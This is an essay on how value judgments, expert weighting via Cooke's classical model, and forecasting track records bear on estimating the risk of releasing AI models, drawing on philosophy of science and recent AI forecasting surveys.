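This argument assumes that someone can estimate a risk without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. By the same reasoning, a tester who writes that a model can't help anyone build a weapon has already decided how much risk of error is tolerable.

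Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. The probability may be high enough to inoculate pet monkeys but too low to inoculate children. A scientist who declares the batch safe gives the physician the wrong advice, and one who applies the strictest standard and declares it unsafe gives the vet the wrong advice. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the physician and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough. An AI company is in a similar position when it uses one risk estimate for both a small trial and a public release.

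Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.5% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, which again requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. His answer has some force, because people can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But Jeffrey admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability and bore little resemblance to actual science, and that such difficulties "may be fatal" to it. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, has since defended Jeffrey's reply with newer theories of rational belief.

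In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas raised a problem that arises before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, or none, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Reading doubtful slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation. Reading them as healthy makes it look safer and could lead to too little regulation. Maine weakened its water standards after an industry-sponsored re-evaluation. Douglas thinks scientists have to weigh these consequences when they classify a doubtful slide, just as we expect drivers to think about whom they might hit.

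AI testers also have to classify ambiguous results. Suppose a model clearly succeeds in 6 of 100 hacking tests and arguably succeeds in another 10. Someone has to decide whether the success rate is 6% or 16%, and that decision may determine which side of the release threshold the forecasts fall on. Douglas argues that adding a margin of error doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to judge whether the margin is accurate enough.

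Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, suggested a way out that he calls hedging, which means openly making a weaker claim, for example by giving a range, reporting the results of several models, or stating what follows if a disputed assumption is true. The tester could report both 6% and 16% and explain the difference, but moving a probability toward the middle is not hedging in Betz's sense. He argued that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns", when no risk of error that would matter to a decision is left. He gave the same answer to the worry about margins, since a full admission of ignorance is itself well supported.

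Claims this safe may be useless. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, give the example of predicting that average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. A forecast that a model's risk is between 0% and 50% would be just as unhelpful to a committee with a 1% threshold. Ward and Creel also report Hicks's objection that deciding which doubts are reasonable requires a value judgment, and Steel's objection that scientists can be unsure even about what is possible.

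Another objection concerns the form of the report. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. For example, if a company's template offers only "low" and "moderate", a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.9% has to decide which word would do less harm if it were wrong. Betz's main example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidance matches the wording of a finding to how well scientists understand the subject. John replied in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

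Douglas is right that values affect the evidence before it reaches a forecaster, but this doesn't justify raising the final probability from 0.5% to 2%. A tester can disclose how they counted the ambiguous runs, and the committee can then ask for the other count. But if a forecaster reports only the 2%, the committee can't recover the 0.5%. Betz points out that Douglas herself favours stating results conditionally on value assumptions. Both would probably accept a report that gives a risk of 0.6% if the ambiguous runs don't count and 1.4% if they do. They would then disagree in practice mostly about the many small choices that nobody notices or has time to report.

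### When the threshold or the number is missing

The division of labour works best when the committee has announced its threshold. If it hasn't, one executive may take a forecast of 0.5% to mean "almost certainly safe" while another finds it frightening. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously put the question that way.

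A forecaster who adjusts a risk estimate out of caution, for a committee that hasn't said how bad each kind of mistake would be, is guessing both at that judgment and at how the committee will react to the number. It would be better to report the actual estimate of 0.5% and explain that releasing the model makes sense only if a wrong release is less than 199 times as bad as a wrong refusal. For any probability p, the break-even ratio is (1 − p)/p. This leaves the comparison to the committee, which is responsible for making it. If the committee still won't make it, no forecast, adjusted or not, can properly settle the release decision.

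When the forecaster also makes the decision, double counting matters less. Someone who quadruples the risk and then applies a 1% threshold makes the same choices as someone who reports the risk honestly and applies a 0.25% threshold. If they know they are doing this, the decision doesn't suffer, but nobody else can later tell from the record whether they were worried about the odds or the stakes. The forecaster can also be tempted to understate the risk. An executive who believes it is 1.5% and badly wants to launch may write down 0.9% rather than admit to exceeding the company's limit. Writing down the probability before anyone discusses the launch would make this harder. So would having other staff assess the risk, which Anthropic's policy requires.

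Separating the roles doesn't give the decision-maker a right to choose the threshold. Betz argued that values should be kept out of expert advice because, in a democracy, legitimate public institutions should choose collective goals. A company executive who sets a threshold for everyone else's risk has no such mandate. If the forecasts are honest, outsiders can at least see what threshold the executive chose.

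The hardest case is when nobody can put a number on the risk. Jeffrey considered a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald that needs no prior probabilities and chooses the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose releasing a harmful model carries a loss of 99 and refusing a safe one a loss of 1, and a test catches 95% of harmful models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the committee releases every model that passes, its expected loss is 4.95 for a harmful model and 0.1 for a safe one. If it always refuses, its expected loss is 0 for a harmful model and 1 for a safe one. Wald's rule favours always refusing, because its worst case is 1 rather than 4.95. However rare harmful models were, the rule would favour relying on the test only if it missed fewer than about 1% of them. Jeffrey objected that anyone who follows the rule is behaving as if this were the worst of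 all possible worlds. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when.

People who won't state a probability may still be willing to say whether the risk is above 1%, or above 0.1%. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses Schervish's result to show that such yes-or-no answers are enough to estimate a proper score without bias. The loss at each threshold depends only on which side of it the forecast falls, so the grader doesn't need the exact forecast. A committee could vary the threshold from one model to the next and still find out how good its advisers are.

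Advisers might be able to give only a range. The climate panel's guidance covers six levels of understanding, from barely understood processes to full probability distributions, with orders of magnitude and ranges in between. If the threshold for release is 1%, a range of 0.01% to 0.5% is enough to release a model, and a range of 2% to 20% is enough to refuse it. A range of 0.1% to 10% isn't enough for either, so the committee needs a rule for such cases, and it can appropriately be cautious when it sets that rule.

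Anthropic applied a rule of this kind when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. But someone still had to decide how much evidence would count as ruling it out. If testers decide this themselves, Rudner's argument applies to them in full. One might be satisfied with 90% confidence and another with 99.9%, and both would write "ruled out" in their reports. A committee that wants its testers to leave caution to others has to tell them how much confidence "ruled out" requires.

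## Rewarding calibration first and sharpness second

A committee can also test its advisers before deciding how much to rely on them. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this, which he calls the classical model. Experts answer test questions as well as the real ones, and their test results determine the weight given to their other answers. The weights depend mainly on calibration, and sharpness mostly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

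*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that analysts had used the model in nearly 80 commissioned studies by March 2015. The subjects included the spread of radioactive material after a nuclear accident, volcanic hazards around Vesuvius, and how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

### From test questions to weights

For each quantity in the model, an expert gives three numbers, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example in which the real question is what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the experts meet in November 2019, a good test question is what share a World Health Organization report due in December will give for recent years.

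The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares p_k, and let s_k be the share of the N true answers that actually fell in range k. Then

gap = 2N × sum over ranges of s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large by bad luck. With ten questions, and misses split evenly between too high and too low, it falls very quickly:

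| True answers outside the expert's 5%–95% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.000005 |

The information score measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are. Let u_k be the fraction of the whole scale that range k covers. For each question,

information = sum over ranges of p_k ln(p_k / u_k)

and the analyst averages this over the questions. The scale usually runs from the lowest to the highest number that anyone gave, or to the true answer if it lies outside them, plus 10% at each end. An expert who spreads their probability evenly over the whole scale has an information score of zero, and so gets no weight however well calibrated they are.

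An expert's weight is

weight = calibration score × information score

if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted mean of the experts' probability distributions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that without a cut-off, honest answers wouldn't necessarily earn the best long-run score. The theory doesn't say where to put it, so analysts usually choose the one that gives the pooled forecast the highest product of calibration and information.

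Averaging the experts' three numbers instead would be simpler, but it tends to produce overconfident forecasts. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, forecasts averaged this way had a calibration score below 0.05.

### A narrow expert and a wide one

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions about percentages. One gives narrow ranges that often miss the true value, and the other gives wide ranges that usually contain it. The numbers below combine several of Hanea and Nane's examples.

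| | Narrow expert | Wide expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 5%, 50% and 95% points | 5, 15, 25 | 30, 50, 70 |
| True answers in each of the four ranges | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.0018 | 0.83 |
| Information score | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.0022 | 0.456 |
| Share of the weight, with no cut-off | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With a cut-off of 0.05, the narrow expert would get no weight at all.

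The real question might be what percentage of novice attackers would succeed with a new model's help. If the experts give their typical answers, the narrow one puts the chance that more than 40% would succeed at 4%, and the wide one puts it at 72.5%. Weighting the experts equally gives a combined chance of 38%, while the classical model gives 72%.

Calibration affects the product most because it varies far more than information. In the 33 more recent studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best calibration score on a panel was typically about 890,000 times the worst. Information scores for 322 experts in older studies ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81. If the narrow expert made their range ten times narrower, saying 14, 15 and 16, their information score would rise only from 1.2 to 3.2. Information matters when calibration is similar. If both experts had scored 0.83 for calibration, the narrow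 one would have received 69% of the weight.

Small differences in calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges on ten questions, but four of the first expert's middle values were exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling below the middle value, so the first expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. The first expert would have received less than half as much weight despite guessing better.

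Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that the Brier score can reward the wrong forecaster. In their example, two forecasters give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95% a hundred times. The first is perfectly calibrated. With the second, it rains 1% of the time after any forecast below 50% and 99% of the time after any forecast above 50%. The second gets a better Brier score (0.18 against 0.34 on the original scale, where lower is better), even though it rains only 1% of the time when they say 45%.

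But a committee would be better off with the second forecaster. Suppose the forecasts are about models causing harm and the release threshold is 10%, so a wrong release counts as a loss of 9 and a wrong refusal as a loss of 1. Acting on the first forecaster's numbers leads to a total loss of 450, and acting on the second's leads to 410. The second also does better at every other threshold between 5% and 95%, and the two tie outside that range. The Brier score therefore ranks the more useful adviser higher in this example. Putting calibration first is easier to justify when the sharpness is false, as with the forecaster who said 0.1% for models with a true risk of 1.5%.

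### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 recent studies, but this was a generous test because they graded the weights on the same questions that had set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on other questions. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions a study is meant to address, so Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights without it and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

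Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* that removing a question gives more weight to the experts who did badly on it. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. If their weights depend on how well they predicted the tosses, each gets half the weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. Removing one tail raises the first expert's weight to four-fifths and lowers the pooled chance of that tail to 32%. Removing one head likewise lowers its pooled chance to 32%. Cooke instead split the questions in half in 13 studies, using each half to predict the other, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

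Colson and Cooke recount that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies, though Lin and Cheng's figures differed from those produced by the standard software. Colson and Cooke then tried every possible split of the questions in the 33 newer studies. For their main result, they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. When Colson and Cooke added 40 older studies and averaged over all sizes of split, performance weights had the higher product in 54 of the 73 studies.

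The performance-weighted forecasts won because they were sharper. On new questions, they were twice as informative as the equally weighted forecasts but less well calibrated, with a calibration score about 75% as high in the 80% splits. A committee that mainly fears false reassurance might not want to give up calibration for sharpness.

The 80% splits also favour sharpness, because a study with ten questions has only two left for the test, too few to reveal much miscalibration. Colson and Cooke accept that this weakens the test but note that it affects both methods equally. When they used half the questions for the test, performance weights won in 22 of 33 studies, a weaker result that would still happen by chance only 4% of the time. Performance weights lost at every split size in one study, about surgical procedures.

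Newer work supports the idea that some experts really are better than others. Nane and Cooke took 49 studies with 526 experts and randomly shuffled answers among each panel's members, which removes any lasting difference between them. In 36 of the 49 studies, the best real expert was better calibrated than the best member of a typical shuffled panel. If experts differed only by luck, this would happen in about half the studies.

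They also looked at the expert on each panel whose middle values were closest to the truth. These experts had a median calibration score of only 0.02, compared with 0.29 for equally weighted panels, but their information scores were much higher. A company that promotes whoever makes the best single guesses could therefore easily promote someone who is overconfident in those guesses.

### Expert panels on AI risk

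Several groups have asked human experts for structured estimates of AI risk since 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company's systems was to succeed in creating and using malware there. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put the chance at 25% without AI.

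The experts considered five hacking tasks from Cybench, a set of security challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They used a version of the Delphi method, with two rounds and a discussion in between. They had 15 minutes per task and didn't need to agree.

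The estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the questions. The rest still disagreed widely. The team averaged their estimates, so a poor judge of the odds counted as much as a good one.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar two-round procedure to whole chains of events. For each step, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. These answers are already close to the three numbers the classical model needs. But for one model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, each expert must make and explain 50 such estimates, so adding test questions would be a burden.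 *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the discussion between the rounds, which focuses on the estimates where experts disagree most.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest panel, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. It defines a catastrophe by thresholds such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

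The highest figure Saeri and colleagues highlight was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, and it would shrink as more experts joined even if they all made the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The figures also cover the whole world over five years, so a committee can't learn from them how much risk one more release would add.

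Other researchers have replaced the human experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) does this in discussion panels, and *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) does it with Cooke's weights.

### Questions close enough to the real one

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane therefore prefer to test experts on predictions from the same field whose answers will arrive soon after the experts meet, and to use past results from a neighbouring field only as a last resort. They also recommend varied test questions in the same format as the real ones, and at least 15 of them for up to 35 real questions.

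An AI company could test forecasters by asking how many of 100 unpublished hacking tasks a new model will solve, or what share of novices will complete a laboratory procedure with its help in a study whose results are due soon. Staff who have seen the results couldn't take part, which might exclude some of the people who know the model best. These questions also concern what a model can do, and someone who is good at predicting its abilities may be poor at predicting whether criminals will use it or whether safeguards will stop them.

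The answers may also depend on one another. If a new model is stronger than everyone expected, it will beat their predictions on many tests at once, and that one surprise will make well-calibrated experts look incompetent. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated this kind of dependence and found that the usual score wrongly rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. The simplest correction replaces N with this smaller number in the formula for the gap. If the narrow and wide experts' ten questions were equivalent to only six independent ones, the narrow expert's share of the weight would rise from 0.5% to about 7%.

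Adding similar questions helps only up to a point. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones. A company would do better to ask about different things, such as hacking, laboratory work and how long testers need to get around a safeguard.

A committee with a 1% threshold also needs experts who can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1.5% risk. Experts who are good at giving 5% and 95% points may still be bad at this, and the committee can't find out from a short test, because events this rare will probably not happen during it. Cooke also proposed a version of the classical model for yes-or-no events, but Hanea and Nane say it has few applications and needs many more test questions. The classical model is therefore better suited to the separate steps of a risk estimate, such as how much a model helps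 someone write malware, than to the final probability of serious harm.

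## Can skill at forecasting AI risk be measured?

A company could also grade its forecasters by waiting to see which releases cause serious harm, but the wait would be very long. Anyone who wants to reward sharpness needs some check of this kind, because false sharpness can be worse for a committee than hedging.

Suppose no release ever causes serious harm. If every release really carried a 1% risk, the chance of n harmless releases in a row would be

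0.99ⁿ

Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis when results like theirs would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if it were true. The chance of 298 harmless releases in a row is just above 5%, and the chance of 299 is 4.95%. Even a perfect record therefore needs 299 releases to reject a 1% rate. For other rates, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate:

| Rate of serious harm | Harmless releases needed to reject it |
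|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one release does cause serious harm, the 299 becomes 473.

At 30 comparable models a year, 299 releases would take ten years, and the models wouldn't stay comparable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Harmless releases in the first year would therefore be poor evidence about models released in the tenth year.

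A record of 299 harmless releases would also not show which forecasters can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score measures that ability with a term called resolution, which is zero for every forecaster when none of the models is harmful.

A single event can also reverse the ranking. Suppose one forecaster always puts the chance of serious harm from a release at 0.1% and another always puts it at 2%. After 100 harmless releases, the evidence favours the first by about 7 to 1. If the next release causes serious harm, the total evidence favours the second by about 3 to 1.

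When a developer withholds a model, nobody can grade the people who warned about its release on the outcome. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so nobody will learn whether releasing it would have caused serious harm. Safeguards cause a similar problem, because a model that does no harm with them in place might still have been dangerous without them.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, compared two groups of people forecasting catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the groups as specialists in subjects related to existential risk and superforecasters with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. The 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters forecast alone at first, then in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams. The institute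 rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

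Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the disagreement. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% chance that AI won't have caused extinction by then, and the specialists' figure implies 97%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. Extinction caused by AI would favour the specialists, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

### What happened to the short-run forecasts

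The tournament also asked about the near future, partly to find out whether people who forecast it well hold particular views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts.

The specialists came closer on AI progress. Three of the four questions were about how well language models would do on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

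| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But they may be dependent, like Calleo's test questions, and count as only one surprise. In that case, they favour the specialists by only about 3 to 1.

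The specialists' optimism about technology made their climate forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. People who always expect fast technological progress would score well on the AI questions and poorly on the climate ones, without special insight into either.

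Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So short-run questions can reveal differences in skill, but they showed little difference between these two groups. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the best group would have.

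Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. They would not help a committee choose between 0.38% and 3%. But this was a weak test of whether skill carries over to long-run questions, because it mixed questions about hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks and couldn't check long-run forecasts against outcomes.

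### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which tracks their numerical forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society.

A model soon came close to some of these forecasts. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, this time at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians as 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

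In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table gives some of Todd's examples.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
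| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a major open mathematical problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. The researchers' forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences.

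Despite these striking misses, forecasters did well on other questions. Todd notes that most people were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with one clear exception. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the hacking test and the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Some respondents had thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores because these could attract scrutiny, so their mistake was partly about what companies would disclose.

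### The revisions of November 2026

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research in 2027. The group's members grade and revise their forecasts unusually often, so readers can see their errors in both directions.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Several of the scenario's authors had already shifted their forecasts to later dates during 2025, according to FutureSearch (2026), and two of them shifted back to earlier dates in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

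In August the group's forecast dates barely changed, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

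All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

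Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many of the people who updated should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going.

Nobody knows yet whether the new dates are right. The surprise in November was about how fast research was moving, and the AI researcher the group is forecasting doesn't exist. One surprise on an event given a 4% chance is also weak evidence of poor calibration. The timing is more worrying, because the surprise came so soon after the group had become more confident.

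### Too hedged, too sharp or wrong in direction?

In most of the errors in 2025 and 2026, people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Sharpness sometimes made the error worse. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad was confident and too low. Extremizing it away from one half by a factor of 1.5, as someone might do with a pooled forecast, would have lowered it to 0.36%.

Todd's early errors came partly from hedging. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two. The midpoint is a defensible average for someone who thinks both trends are equally likely, but they should expect it to miss whichever trend turns out to be right. A forecast with two peaks, one for each trend, would have represented what Todd knew more accurately.

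Moving every forecast toward the middle would have improved the 2.3% forecast, but moving it toward a record of little change could have made it worse. The AI Futures Project's forecasts needed correcting first toward slower progress and then toward faster. To correct forecasts like these, a committee would have to know which way they are wrong, and that can change within a year, so a general preference for bold or modest forecasters can't fix them.

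Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate harm. They can underestimate what models will be able to do and overestimate how harmfully people will use them, and the two errors might roughly cancel out.

### Nearer questions

The final outcomes are too rare to measure forecasters' skill, so forecasters need questions that resolve sooner. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

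To simplify, suppose only those two scenarios are possible. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

If rapid progress on benchmarks persuades the expert to raise the 20% to 60%, the overall risk becomes 3.4%. Benchmark questions can show whether 20% was too low, but they give little information about the 5% and 1% risk estimates. Another forecaster might expect the same progress but put the risk in the rapid scenario at 0.1%, and benchmark results could not show which forecaster was more accurate about that risk.

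The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for shorter-term questions that would separate people who disagree about AI risk. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 participants, including a concerned group that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most.

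A good forecasting question can test whether sceptical and concerned forecasters update as they promised, but still leave them far from agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sceptic at 0.12% would move to 1% if some alarming event happened by 2030, and gives that event a 10% chance. To be consistent, the sceptic must drop to about 0.02% if it doesn't happen. The event would raise the sceptic's estimate about eightfold, but that estimate would still be only a twentieth of the concerned group's.

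Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Once a model scores 94% on FrontierMath, questions about that test reveal little about which forecasters are more skilled. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Language models can answer far more short-run questions than people can, so researchers can measure their skill more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. The institute now publishes the median forecast of four leading models. In September it was 6% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, compared with 2% from the panel's experts on a similar question. The benchmark result is a reason to take the 6% seriously, but it can't show which figure is closer to the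 truth, because skill on short-run questions may not carry over to long-run ones, for models or for people.

### Incidents and near misses

Smaller disasters are more common than large ones and closer to what a release committee fears. Near misses, such as an attack that someone stops in time, are more common still. Suppose there are 20 near misses for every release that causes serious harm. A 1% rate of serious harm would then imply near misses in about 20% of releases. Observing 14 releases without a near miss would be enough to reject that 1% rate, instead of 299 releases without serious harm.

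That saving depends entirely on the ratio of near misses to disasters. If there are only five near misses for each disaster, rejecting the 1% rate takes 59 releases. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the ratio, and it would change whenever safeguards or reporting improved. A company that looks harder for near misses will find more of them, even if its models are no more dangerous. A forecaster who predicts near misses well understands something about how systems fail, but may still be wrong about how often failures become disasters.

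Actual harm is harder to overlook, but it may still take years to appear. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies only about a 16% chance by 2031. The panel most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. An event that kills 50 people may have little in common with one that kills a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times as many.

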